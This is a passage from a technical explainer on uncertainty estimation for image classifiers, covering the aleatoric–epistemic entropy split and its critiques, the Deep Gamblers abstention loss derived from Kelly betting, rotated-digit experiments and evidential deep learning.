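An AUROC of 7.1% is far worse than guessing. It means that the attacked photograph had lower entropy than the unattacked one in about 93% of random pairs. This happens because the attacks raise the probability of a wrong class, which usually lowers entropy. Abstaining when entropy was low would have caught most of these attacks, but it would also have rejected the clear photographs that the network classifies best.

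Mutual information can do better than entropy despite the bound. Suppose an ordinary photograph has 0.60 bits of entropy, of which 0.02 are mutual information, and an attacked one has 0.10 bits, of which 0.05 are mutual information. Only mutual information ranks the attacked photograph as more suspicious. Smith and Gal suspected that many ordinary photographs in the collection looked ambiguous to the network, which would explain their high entropy.

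The advantage was modest, however. When Smith and Gal counted only the fast-gradient attacks that changed the label, mutual information scored 49.7%, no better than guessing. They did not claim that dropout was a convincing defence.

### Complete ignorance gets a low score

Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics of the split but dispute what its parts measure. With two classes, a learner may be unsure about θ, the true probability of class A for some input. Its belief is a distribution over the possible values of θ. In one case, the learner knows nothing and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. In the other, as in the example of two opposite models from *Position*, the learner has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, which it considers equally plausible.

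The average θ is one half in both cases, so predictive entropy is 1 bit. For the two-point belief, each possibility has zero entropy, and all of the 1 bit is mutual information. For the uniform belief, the average entropy is

∫₀¹ [−θ log₂ θ − (1 − θ) log₂(1 − θ)] dθ = 1 / (2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits

This leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information. By this measure, the learner that has no information about θ has roughly a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty of the learner that has narrowed θ to two values. Most of the uninformed learner's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, although it has no evidence that the input is ambiguous.

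Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. That is reasonable for choosing which example to label next, the purpose for which researchers first proposed the split. A single label settles the two-point belief but reveals little about θ under the uniform one. Mutual information can mislead when deciding whether to abstain, because an unfamiliar input looks the same as a genuinely ambiguous one if every ensemble member gives all classes roughly equal probabilities.

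Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before a model has seen any data, its total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both are measured on the same scale, the aleatoric part must then be zero, even if the classes overlap. In practice, the aleatoric part is estimated from models that may be wrong. When Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles on growing shares of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate, which is the average entropy of the members' predictions, started high and fell in three of four cases, although the true ambiguity of the images had not changed.

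### Squares and polygons

In another experiment, Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to distinguish tall rectangles from wide ones, with a clear gap between the two classes. They then showed the networks increasingly square rectangles, as well as random polygons with three to five corners, which belonged to neither class. They expected the squares to raise mainly aleatoric uncertainty and the polygons to raise epistemic uncertainty. They compared a deep ensemble of ten networks with ten draws from a Laplace approximation.

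| Test images | Deep ensemble | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangles approaching squares | Mostly higher average member entropy | Mostly higher mutual information |
| Random polygons | Both parts higher | Almost only mutual information higher |

Both methods showed some uncertainty in each test, but they attributed it differently. The Laplace approximation gave much the same diagnosis for squares as for polygons. Total uncertainty also differed widely between the methods, with the Laplace approximation reporting about five times as much for the polygons.

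Steep transitions between classes can produce this pattern. In the earlier example with M = 30, a network gave one class a probability of 0.998 at the halfway image, even though its label switched only a tenth of the path away. If two such networks switch on opposite sides of the halfway image, each gives 0.998 to a different class. Predictive entropy is then 1 bit, of which about 0.98 bits are mutual information. The split therefore classifies the image as unfamiliar, even if any person would see it as evenly balanced between the two classes.

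The Laplace approximation's diagnosis may be more reasonable than Wimmer and colleagues' expectation implies. A rectangle 1% taller than it is wide has a definite label under the rule that defines the classes, and training on more near-squares would help a network find that label. Only an exact square has no correct label. No such rule determines the label of the rotated 9, so whether more data would help depends on how people would label the extra images.

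### The two parts rise and fall together

The split is useful only if some inputs score high on one part and low on the other. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh tested this on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024). They computed the average member entropy and mutual information for twelve methods that produce many predictions per image, including deep ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two scores, which is 1 when both put the images in exactly the same order.

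The correlation between the "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. An image with high "aleatoric" uncertainty nearly always had high "epistemic" uncertainty too, so a user would learn little more from both estimates than from one.

Some correlation between ambiguity and unfamiliarity is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet and networks train on fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of a plain network and a distance from the training data in the network's internal features.

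Mutual information was often not the best score for spotting unfamiliar images either. Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods, and the one that did best at this task did only as well as a plain network when they used the parts of the split instead of its best-performing score. Their unfamiliar images were ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, so each still belonged to one of the learned classes. Images from entirely new classes could give a different result.

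Other work has found similar problems. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022) reported in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* that aleatoric estimates are unreliable outside the training distribution and that ensembles are best overall at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 91% between the two estimates for one Bayesian network, in a task that doesn't involve photographs of objects.

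*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) proposes a better goal than low correlation: each estimate should follow its own source of uncertainty and should not respond to the other, beyond whatever the two sources share. Both conditions are necessary. A method that reports total uncertainty under two names meets the first condition, because the total rises with either source. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, say that no current method fully meets the standard.

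Toure and Stephens also found evidence that the problem doesn't come only from the formula. They randomly replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and measured how much mutual information changed with it. In a Bayesian network trained from scratch, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in average member entropy. When they attached a Bayesian last layer to a frozen, pretrained network, it changed by between 0.74% and 1.83%.

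Mucsányi and colleagues also started from pretrained networks, so Toure and Stephens suggest that poor approximations of the posterior partly explain the high correlations. This is plausible, but one experiment compared averages over a whole test set as the labels got noisier, while the other compared individual images within a test set. A method could do well on the first comparison and still fail to separate an ambiguous photograph from an unfamiliar one.

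### Newer measures

The entropy split is still common, for example in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026). But *probly* (2026) lists several alternatives, based on variance, distances between distributions, other scoring rules, or sets of probability distributions. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) derived nine measures, including the standard split, by varying which model makes the prediction and what stands in for the unknown true model. In their tests no measure was best at everything, and the ranking also depended on how they sampled the members.

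The variance-based split treats each class as a yes-or-no question and uses the variance of the members' probabilities as the epistemic part. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this split on the grounds that it avoids the faults Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information. It avoids two of them. Variance stays the same when a belief moves without changing its spread, and it grows whenever a belief spreads out around the same average. But it still gives the completely ignorant learner the lower score, because the variance of θ is 1/12 for the uniform belief and 1/4 for the two-point belief.

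Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that each uncertainty measure follows from a choice of loss, so it is a mistake to look for a single correct one. Logarithmic loss leads to average entropy and mutual information, while squared loss leads to the variance split. Whether disagreement among the networks counts as epistemic also depends on how their owner will use them. If the owner will use one member picked at random, disagreement is uncertainty about which model will make the prediction. If the owner will always average all the members, the same disagreement becomes part of the ensemble's entropy.

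Their derivation contains a third term besides the two familiar ones. With logarithmic loss, it is the divergence of the ensemble's average prediction from the true probabilities, so nobody can calculate it from the networks' outputs alone. It would be large in one of Smith and Gal's holes, where entropy and mutual information are both small. Dividing the ensemble's uncertainty differently would not reveal it.

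Toure and Stephens keep mutual information but divide it among the classes. They start from the curvature of the entropy function. With natural logarithms, the second derivative of −p ln p is −1/p, so a small spread in the members' probabilities lowers their average entropy by about half the variance divided by the mean. This gives each class k a contribution of

Cₖ = Var(pₖ) / (2 × mean of pₖ)

The contributions add up to approximately the mutual information. Entropy doesn't show which classes share the probability, which matters for the rotated digit, and the contributions partly fix this. If the members disagree about 6 and 9 for one image and about 5 and 9 for another, the contributions will differ even if the mutual information is the same.

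The approximation is good for small disagreements and poor for large ones. If one member gives 0.6 and 0.4 to two classes and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, the contributions add up to 0.029 bits, which matches the exact value. If the members are certain of opposite classes, the contributions add up to 0.72 bits, but the exact value is 1 bit. Toure and Stephens provide a check that flags inputs where the formula is unreliable. They also acknowledge that the sum, like mutual information, gives complete ignorance a low score.

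They tested the method on 39,970 photographs of the retina, graded for eye disease caused by diabetes. Missing one of the two serious grades is much worse than a false alarm, so they abstained on the images where the larger of those two grades' contributions to the uncertainty was highest. At 80% coverage, the network classified 30.2% of the remaining serious cases as safe, compared with 33.9% when it abstained by mutual information and 40.1% by entropy. When they used dropout instead of their Bayesian network, the advantage over mutual information, averaged over all coverage levels, almost disappeared. The method also requires someone to decide in advance which classes matter most, which is more natural for eye disease than for digits.

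*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains two separate outputs instead of dividing one entropy into parts. One output predicts the model's errors, and the other predicts how much human annotators disagree about an input. Annotator disagreement is close to what a user wants to know about a sideways 9, which is whether people would hesitate over it. But the training data need labels from several people for each input, and such labels are scarce. In 2024, Mucsányi and colleagues knew of only two larger datasets that had them, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10.

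## How is a network trained to abstain by placing bets?

*Deep Gamblers* (Liu et al.) treats classification as gambling and needs only one label per training image. The network has one output for each class and an extra output for money that the gambler doesn't bet. This reserve is the rejection score. The method needs one network and one pass per image, whereas ensembles need many networks and dropout needs many passes.

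### The horse race

The mathematics comes from *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which describes a gambler who receives tips over a private wire, some of them wrong. Staking everything each time maximises expected wealth, but sooner or later a wrong tip leaves the gambler with nothing. Kelly maximised the long-run growth rate instead. Each bet multiplies the gambler's money by some factor, and this rate is the average logarithm of that factor. If three tips in four are right and a winning £1 bet returns £2, the gambler should stake half of the money each time, and the total will grow by about 14% per bet on average over the long run.

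Liu and colleagues use a race with m horses, exactly one of which wins. A bet of £1 on the winner returns £o, including the stake, and a bet on any other horse returns nothing. A gambler bets a share bᵢ of their money on each horse i and keeps a share r in reserve, and the shares add up to one. If horse j wins, the gambler's money is multiplied by o·bⱼ + r.

In a classifier, each image is a race, each class is a horse, and the true label is the winner. The image plays the part of the tip. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the gambler's return:

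loss = −ln(o·bⱼ + r)

Here j is the true class. The m bets and the reserve come from one softmax with m + 1 outputs. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) still describes the method as a classifier with one extra class for abstention.

Suppose the payoff o is 2.2 and the network bets 0.8 on 9 and 0.1 on 6, with 0.1 in reserve. If the label is 9, the money is multiplied by 1.86 and the loss is −0.62. If the label is 6, the money is multiplied by 0.32 and the loss is 1.14. If the label is any other digit, only the reserve is left and the loss is 2.30. A reserve of 0.1 therefore limits the loss to 2.30 however bad the bets are, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

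The appendix to *Deep Gamblers* gives the loss as −ln(bⱼ + r/o). This differs from the first version only by the constant ln o, so it trains the network the same way. When the reserve r is zero, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy.

Two of the paper's three theorems connect betting with ordinary classification. One is that a gambler who must bet all their money should divide it among the horses in proportion to their probabilities of winning, whatever the payoffs. A classifier trained with cross-entropy is like this gambler because it must always divide its whole stake among the classes. The other is that a tip raises the best possible growth rate of the gambler's money by the mutual information between the tip and the winner. In classification, the image is the tip and the label is the winner, so this quantity measures how much an image reveals about its label, not how far several networks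 disagree. If ten digits are equally common and every image identifies its digit perfectly, the mutual information is 3.32 bits, and the tip makes the gambler's return ten times larger in each race.

### The range of useful payoffs

The third theorem limits the payoff o. If o is less than 1, even a winning bet loses money, so the gambler should reserve everything. If o is greater than m, the gambler can profit whichever horse wins by betting an equal amount on each, so the gambler should reserve nothing. Only payoffs between 1 and m make the choice between betting and reserving depend on the image. A NeurIPS reviewer called this theorem "kind of obvious" and the other two fairly direct transpositions of known results, but considered the link between the two fields a strong point.

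A payoff below m corresponds to a racetrack that keeps part of the stakes. With ten horses and a payoff of 2.2, a pound spread evenly over all of them returns 22p, so betting is worthwhile only for a gambler with good information. Lowering the payoff makes betting less attractive and encourages the network to reserve more.

Liu and colleagues chose the payoff by trying values in steps of 0.2. They searched from 2 to 9.8 on CIFAR-10, from 2 to 8 on SVHN (images of house numbers), and from 1.2 to 2 on photographs of cats and dogs.

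### Setting the threshold

After training, the classifier gives the label with the largest bet unless the reserve is above a threshold. The designer sets this threshold using validation images, which the network has not trained on. Liu and colleagues set aside 2,000 such images for CIFAR-10.

Changing the coverage requires only a new threshold. SelectiveNet, the leading competitor at the time, used a separate output to decide whether to answer, and its users had to choose the coverage before training. The payoff, however, is fixed during training, and the best payoff can differ from one coverage to another. Trying payoffs from 2 to 9.8 means training about 40 networks.

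### Starting with ordinary cross-entropy

A network that has not yet learned to recognise anything has no basis for betting on one class over another. At a payoff of 2.2, spreading a pound over ten equally likely classes returns 22p, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to keep the whole pound in reserve. Liu and colleagues found that networks with small payoffs sometimes did this and never recovered. On CIFAR-10, training failed this way at payoffs below 6.3.

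The gradient of the loss explains why it is hard to recover. During training, each example raises the raw score of its true class. Under cross-entropy, the push is 1 − bⱼ. Under the gambler's loss, it is

o·bⱼ / (o·bⱼ + r) − bⱼ

Suppose a network reserves 0.9 and bets 0.01 on each of ten classes. At a payoff of 2.2, the push is about 0.014. An ordinary network that gives each class a probability of 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, about 65 times as large. A network that reserves nearly everything is therefore very slow to learn better bets.

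The remedy is to start with ordinary cross-entropy and switch to the gambler's loss once the network can recognise the classes. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues used cross-entropy for the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data) when the payoff was below 6.3. On SVHN, they used it for the first 50 epochs when the payoff was below 6.0, and on the cats and dogs dataset, for the first 50 epochs at every payoff.

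*Self-Adaptive Training* (2021), a later method built on the official Deep Gamblers code, used 300 epochs and halved the learning rate every 25 epochs. On that schedule, 100 epochs of cross-entropy would be a third of the training, and the learning rate would be a sixteenth of its original value when the gambler's loss took over.

*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* (2020), a follow-up with the same first author, proposed a payoff that adjusts itself to each image:

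o = (Σₖ bₖ)² / Σₖ bₖ²

This is 10 if the bets are spread evenly over ten classes, 2 if split equally between two, and 1 if all on one. The payoff therefore starts high, when the network would be most likely to reserve everything, and falls as the network becomes more confident. The CIFAR-10 experiments still began with ten epochs of cross-entropy training.

### The ideal reserve

Liu and colleagues remark that when the class probabilities are known, the Kuhn–Tucker conditions give the best reserve without any training. These conditions extend the usual way of finding an optimum, which is to set a derivative to zero, to problems where some quantities can't be negative.

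Let pᵢ be the true probability of class i. The gambler chooses the bets and the reserve to maximise

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(o·bᵢ + r)

The shares must be nonnegative and add up to one. Increasing the share bet on class i raises the objective at the rate o·pᵢ / (o·bᵢ + r), and increasing the share held in reserve raises it at the rate Σᵢ pᵢ / (o·bᵢ + r). At the best allocation, all options that receive money have the same rate, since otherwise the gambler could gain by moving money from one to another. Options that receive no money have an equal or lower rate.

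To find the common rate, multiply each use's rate by its share of the money and add the results. The total is Σᵢ pᵢ, which is 1. Since the shares also add up to 1, the common rate must be 1. For every class that receives a bet, this gives

o·bᵢ + r = o·pᵢ, so bᵢ = pᵢ − r/o

The gambler therefore bets on a class only if its probability is greater than r/o. Let A be the set of these classes, |A| their number and P_A their total probability. Adding the bets and the reserve gives P_A − |A|·r/o + r = 1, and therefore

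r = o(1 − P_A) / (o − |A|)

The formula requires |A| to be less than o. If no class has a probability greater than 1/o, A is empty and the gambler reserves everything.

The procedure for finding A starts with a reserve r of 1 and goes through the classes from most to least probable. It adds each class whose probability is greater than r/o, recalculates r after each addition, and stops at the first class that fails. Kelly derived the same rule for horses with different payoffs, where the reserve is (1 − P_A) / (1 − σ) and σ is the sum of 1/payoff over the horses in A. With equal payoffs, σ is |A|/o, and the two formulas are identical.

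Suppose there are ten classes and the payoff is 2.2, the value for the best single CIFAR-10 network in *Deep Gamblers*. Two classes have a probability of 0.48 each, and the other eight share the remaining 0.04. Both of the likely classes pass the test, so the gambler reserves 2.2 × 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.44 and bets 0.28 on each. The gambler ends with about 1.06 if either of these classes is correct and 0.44 if neither is.

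| Class probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Ideal reserve, o = 1.8 | Ideal reserve, o = 2.2 | Ideal reserve, o = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.48 on each of two classes, the rest spread evenly | 1.32 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| Exact tie between two classes | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact tie between three classes | 1.58 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 2.24 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

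### A perfect tie can get no reserve

At a payoff of 2.2, the ideal reserve for an exact tie between 6 and 9 is 0, even lower than for an image with a probability of 0.96 on one digit. This is because the gambler can bet half the money on each digit and be certain of a return of 1.1. With three equally likely digits, splitting the money equally would return 0.73, so the gambler should reserve everything.

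The ideal reserve is zero whenever the payoff is above 2 and all the probability is on two classes, however that probability is divided between them. A split of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore gets the same score as an even split. If no other digit had any probability, the ideal reserve would stay at zero the whole time a 9 was turning into a 6.

The ideal reserve is also very sensitive to the probability of the remaining classes. If two classes are tied and the other eight share a small remainder, the ideal reserve at a payoff of 2.2 is 11 times that remainder, so it rises from 0 to 1 as the remainder grows from 0% to 9%. The remainder therefore determines the score, even though it is a poor indicator of whether a person would hesitate between 6 and 9.

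A payoff below 2 avoids this problem because the gambler then bets on at most one class. If that class has probability p, the ideal reserve is o(1 − p)/(o − 1), which ranks images in the same order as one minus the largest probability, except that all images with a top probability at or below 1/o tie at a reserve of 1. A threshold on the reserve is then equivalent to Chow's rule. For example, at a payoff of 1.8, a threshold of 0.45 means abstaining when the top probability is below 0.8, as Chow's rule does when the penalty for abstaining is 0.2. With two classes, any useful payoff is below 2, so the ideal reserve always has this form.

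*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* also gives the formula for a single bet, along with the result that the gambler should reserve everything when the payoff is below 1/p. The formula is correct when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, as it is with random labelling errors. But for two classes with a probability of 0.48 each and a payoff of 2.2, it gives a reserve of 0.95 instead of 0.44, because it leaves out the second bet.

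The derivation also fits most of what Liu and colleagues observed when they varied the payoff. Lower payoffs made networks hold more in reserve, and the ideal reserve never rises as the payoff increases. (The follow-up paper says that a higher payoff encourages abstention, but its own formula implies the opposite.) They also found that large payoffs worked poorly at low coverage, because the reserves became so small that numerical error affected them. At a payoff of 6, the ideal reserve is exactly zero for any image whose probability is all on five or fewer classes, so the reserve can't rank these images. When the payoff was close to 1, the trained network did not reach a small training error. The ideal gambler is also cautious at such payoffs, and at 1.1 it bets only on a class with a probability above 0.91.

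But the ideal reserve doesn't explain why training failed at larger payoffs. For a clear image whose label is certain, the gambler should bet everything at any payoff above 1. The follow-up study found that learning almost stopped on MNIST when half the labels were wrong and the payoff was below about 8.2. With a probability of 0.5 on the correct label, the ideal gambler would reserve everything only if the payoff was below 2. At payoffs between 2 and about 8.2, then, a better solution existed, but training did not reach it.

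### Nothing in the ideal score measures distance

The ideal reserve depends only on the payoff and the class probabilities, not on how far an input lies from the training data. If an unfamiliar character and a slightly untidy 7 have the same class probabilities, with 0.96 on 7, they get the same reserve. A picture of a teapot has no true digit probabilities to put into the formula.

The loss also doesn't constrain what the network does with unfamiliar inputs, since they don't appear in training. If the training images are clear and correctly labeled, the network gets the lowest possible loss by betting everything on the right class and reserving nothing. A high reserve on a teapot therefore depends on how the network extrapolates. Far from the training data, one output can end up with all the probability, as in Ulmer and Cinà's networks, and that output could just as easily be one of the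 classes as the reserve.

A trained network computes its reserve from a separate raw score instead of applying the ideal formula to its own class probabilities, so the reserve can differ from the ideal, for better or worse. For example, it could be high on a two-way tie where the formula gives zero. Any advantage over a score calculated from the true class probabilities must come from what the network learns in training.

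### A better representation

Liu and colleagues argue that the gambler's loss helps because it leads the network to a "qualitatively different and better hidden representation", meaning the features it calculates before its final outputs. They accept that the ideal reserve follows from the class probabilities, and argue that the learned score is not the core of their method.

"Deep Gamblers" suggests that a suitable payoff makes the network learn more from images it is sure about and less from the others. The gradient supports part of this explanation, because an image with a high reserve has little effect on the network. The slow learning that can trap a network at the start of training could therefore be useful later, when some of the remaining difficult images have wrong labels.

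*Learning Not to Learn in the Presence of Noisy Labels* provides evidence for this mechanism. On MNIST with some labels deliberately corrupted, the trained network had reserves below 0.5 for correctly labelled images and higher reserves for mislabelled ones. When 80% of the labels were wrong, test accuracy was 21.7% with ordinary training, 46.7% with the gambler's loss and a fixed payoff, and 95.0% with automatic payoffs. These results show that the loss can protect a network from bad labels, but they are less informative about blends and unfamiliar inputs, where the difficulty is in the image.

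Liu and colleagues trained a small four-layer network on MNIST for ten epochs with each loss, then plotted the features from its second-to-last layer using t-SNE. This method draws the features as points on a flat map and tries to keep similar images close together. With ordinary training, three pairs of digit clusters were mixed together and hard to separate (4 and 9, 3 and 5, and 2 and 7). With the gambler's loss, there were wide gaps between the clusters.

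They also tried one minus the largest probability as the rejection score for the gambler-trained network. It rejected almost the same images as the reserve did, which they reasonably took as a sign that the improvement came from the representation and not from the extra output. A user might therefore get much of the benefit by training with the gambler's loss and then ignoring the reserve.

The t-SNE plots are weaker evidence because t-SNE can distort the distances between clusters, so a wide gap in a plot doesn't establish a wide gap in the features. It is also unclear how much of the representation comes from the gambler's loss when the payoff is small enough to need a long period of cross-entropy training first.

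Even if the clusters are further apart, this may not help with in-between inputs. Clear separation makes it easier to classify ordinary digits correctly, but if it also makes the differences between raw scores larger, it narrows the uncertain zone between two classes. A wide gap between 4 and 9 also doesn't guarantee that an image of a teapot will land in it.

Later work supports the more general claim that how well a rejection score works depends on the representation. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared networks trained in three ways, one of which used the gambler's loss. Eight measurements of last-layer geometry, such as how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the classes are spaced, correlated with the ranking of the detection scores, with coefficients between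 0.37 and 0.70. Scores based on class centres and boundaries worked better when the clusters were tight, while other kinds of score did better when the clusters were looser.

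## What did the rotated digit and outlier experiments show?

If the gambler's loss gives a network better features, the network's reserve should be high on inputs that people find ambiguous or strange. Liu and colleagues presented three small demonstrations of this in 2019, using a rotated 9, a list of the most rejected MNIST digits, and artificial points with an outlying cluster. In the last two, they compared the reserve with predictive entropy and judged the reserve better.

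### A 9 that turns into a 6

Liu and colleagues took one MNIST image of a 9 and rotated it by up to 180 degrees. As the image rotated, the network's label changed from 9 to 5 and then to 6. The reserve was high while the label was 5, and it peaked at the two angles where the label changed. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned to assess uncertainty "in a subtle and meaningful way".

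An ordinary network that gave the same sequence of labels would also have had two entropy peaks, one at each change of label. The reserve could still be the better score, for example if the entropy peaks were so narrow that they missed most of the angles where a person would hesitate. But Liu and colleagues did not report entropy for the rotated images, so the test doesn't compare the two scores.

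They also didn't report the payoff for this test, which makes the peaks hard to interpret. If the payoff was below 2, the formula predicts the peaks, because the ideal reserve is at its maximum at any two-way tie. If the payoff was 2.2, the ideal reserve for an exact tie is zero, so peaks would mean either that some probability remained on other digits or that the trained reserve behaved better than the ideal one.

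The reserve peaked at the boundaries and dipped between them at the sideways 9, which a person might find the hardest image of all. If the threshold lay between the dip and the peaks, the classifier would abstain at two ranges of angles and confidently report a 5 between them.

A high reserve doesn't always lead to abstention. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a rule that accepts a label when the payoff times the largest bet is greater than the reserve. If the payoff is 2.2 and the network bets 0.3 on the digit 5 and reserves 0.6, this rule accepts the 5, because 2.2 × 0.3 = 0.66, which is greater than 0.6.

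### Earlier tests with a rotated 1

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) trained LeNet, a small image network, on MNIST and tested it on 12 images of a 1 rotated to successive angles. It labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. They ran each image through the network 100 times with dropout switched on. For the images labelled as 5s, the probability of a 5 varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 between passes.

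Gal and Ghahramani argued that the network should pass such an image to a person for labeling. They proposed measuring uncertainty by the entropy of the average prediction over many passes, or by the variation ratio, which is the share of passes whose label differs from the most common one.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, repeated the test with another LeNet. With softmax, the network classified the 1 correctly at small angles, but as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high probabilities for both wrong labels. When they trained the network with their own method, its class probabilities fell sharply and its uncertainty rose after about 50 degrees.

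A 9 turned upside down becomes a 6, but a 1 drawn as a plain stroke is still a 1, so rotating it does not lead to a second class. Halfway through the rotation, it is a horizontal dash, which is not a digit. Rotated 1s are therefore closer to anomalous inputs than to inputs that fall between classes.

The two studies used the same type of network and the same digit. As the digit rotated, one network labelled it 1, then 5, then 7, while the other labelled it 1, then 2, then 5. Differences in the images or the training runs may explain this. The wrong labels can change from one experiment to the next, so the angles at which uncertainty peaks can change too.

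The softmax network confidently labeled one rotated image a 2, which shows that softmax does not always give a warning when a digit is badly out of position. But one image can't show how often this happens or which score is better on average. None of the three studies asked people to label the rotated images, so they don't show where a person would hesitate. The studies also don't report what share of the wrong labels a threshold would have caught.

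A stronger test would be easy to design. Researchers could rotate several hundred 9s in small steps and ask several people to label every image. They could then calculate how often each score ranks an image people disagreed about above one they agreed about. They would need to test entropy and the reserve on both kinds of network, training each kind several times.

### Counting evidence

Sensoy and colleagues' method, evidential deep learning, replaces softmax with an output that can represent having no information. For each class k, the network produces an amount of evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. With K classes, the method calculates

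S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1)

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S

u = K / S

Here pₖ is the expected probability of class k, and u is the uncertainty, which later work calls vacuity. The parameters eₖ + 1 define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. More evidence makes this distribution narrower. With no evidence, every set of class probabilities is equally plausible and u is 1.

| Evidence, with ten classes | Vacuity u | Largest expected probability | Entropy of expected probabilities (bits) |
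|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for 9 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 1.25 |
| 40 for 9 and 40 for 6 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.61 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.32 |

Vacuity can separate an ambiguous digit from an unfamiliar image, which entropy alone can't do. But it isn't a good score for deciding when to abstain on ambiguous digits. In the table, the digit with equal evidence for 6 and 9 has lower vacuity than the clear 9 because it has twice as much total evidence. A user who wants to catch both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs needs a second score, such as the entropy of the expected probabilities.

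The training loss for one image is the expected squared error under the Dirichlet distribution. It has two parts:

loss = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

Here yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The first sum measures how wrong the expected probabilities are. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which falls as the evidence grows. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found that these produced excessive evidence and less stable results.

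A penalty for evidence in favour of wrong classes pushes the network towards an "I do not know" output when it can't classify a training image. The penalty reaches full strength only after ten epochs, because a strong penalty from the start could make the network settle on no evidence for images that it might later have learned to classify. *Deep Gamblers* has a similar problem, where small payoffs could lead a network to learn to abstain on every input.

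In their larger tests, Sensoy and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and tested them on letters, then trained on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested on the other five. Their network was much more uncertain on the unfamiliar images than competing methods, including dropout and a deep ensemble. They measured uncertainty by predictive entropy for every method, including their own, to make the comparison fair. The results therefore support a different way of training, and show that entropy can respond strongly to unfamiliar images when the training encourages it.

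A network does well in this comparison if it has high entropy on unfamiliar images, so one with high entropy on every image would also do well. In the table above, even a clear 9 with 40 units of evidence has an entropy of 1.25 bits. But Sensoy and colleagues showed that accuracy on familiar images rose to 100% as they lowered the threshold on u, so the uncertainty was not uniformly high. Overall accuracy was 99.3% on MNIST and 83% on the five CIFAR-10 classes, about the same as the other methods.

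### Does the evidence measure what the network has learned?

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as a network is trained on more data. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls this the data-related principle. Critics of evidential learning doubt that its uncertainty scores can meet this requirement. Training data include the correct class for each example but not how uncertain a learner ought to be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the amount of epistemic uncertainty a method reports is largely arbitrary, partly because this "ground truth" is missing.

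Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what several evidential losses teach a network. They share the earlier paper's conclusion, but say that its proofs are wrong because they give a distribution concentrated on a single point an entropy of 0 instead of minus infinity. In their own analysis, the best possible output for a familiar input x is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

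1 + p(k | x) / λ

for each class k. Here p(k | x) is the true probability of the class, and λ is the weight of a penalty that the designer chooses before training. The amount of training data does not appear in the formula.

Adding the parameters gives S = K + 1/λ, so the ideal vacuity is K / (K + 1/λ). With ten classes, it is 0.09 for every familiar input when λ = 0.01, and 0.5 when λ = 0.1. The ideal vacuity is the same for a clear 9 as for a familiar-looking digit that could equally be a 6 or a 9. It is also the same whether the network was trained on a thousand images or a million.

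The formula is exact for losses based on logarithms. For the squared error that Sensoy and colleagues preferred, Shen and colleagues found that the target is also fixed but has no simple formula. The version of that loss Shen and colleagues analysed also penalises evidence for the correct class, which the original does not, so their analysis doesn't fit the original method perfectly.

However, their experiments agreed with the theory. When they trained evidential networks on more data, test accuracy rose but average epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The aleatoric estimate, which should depend only on the data, changed with λ.

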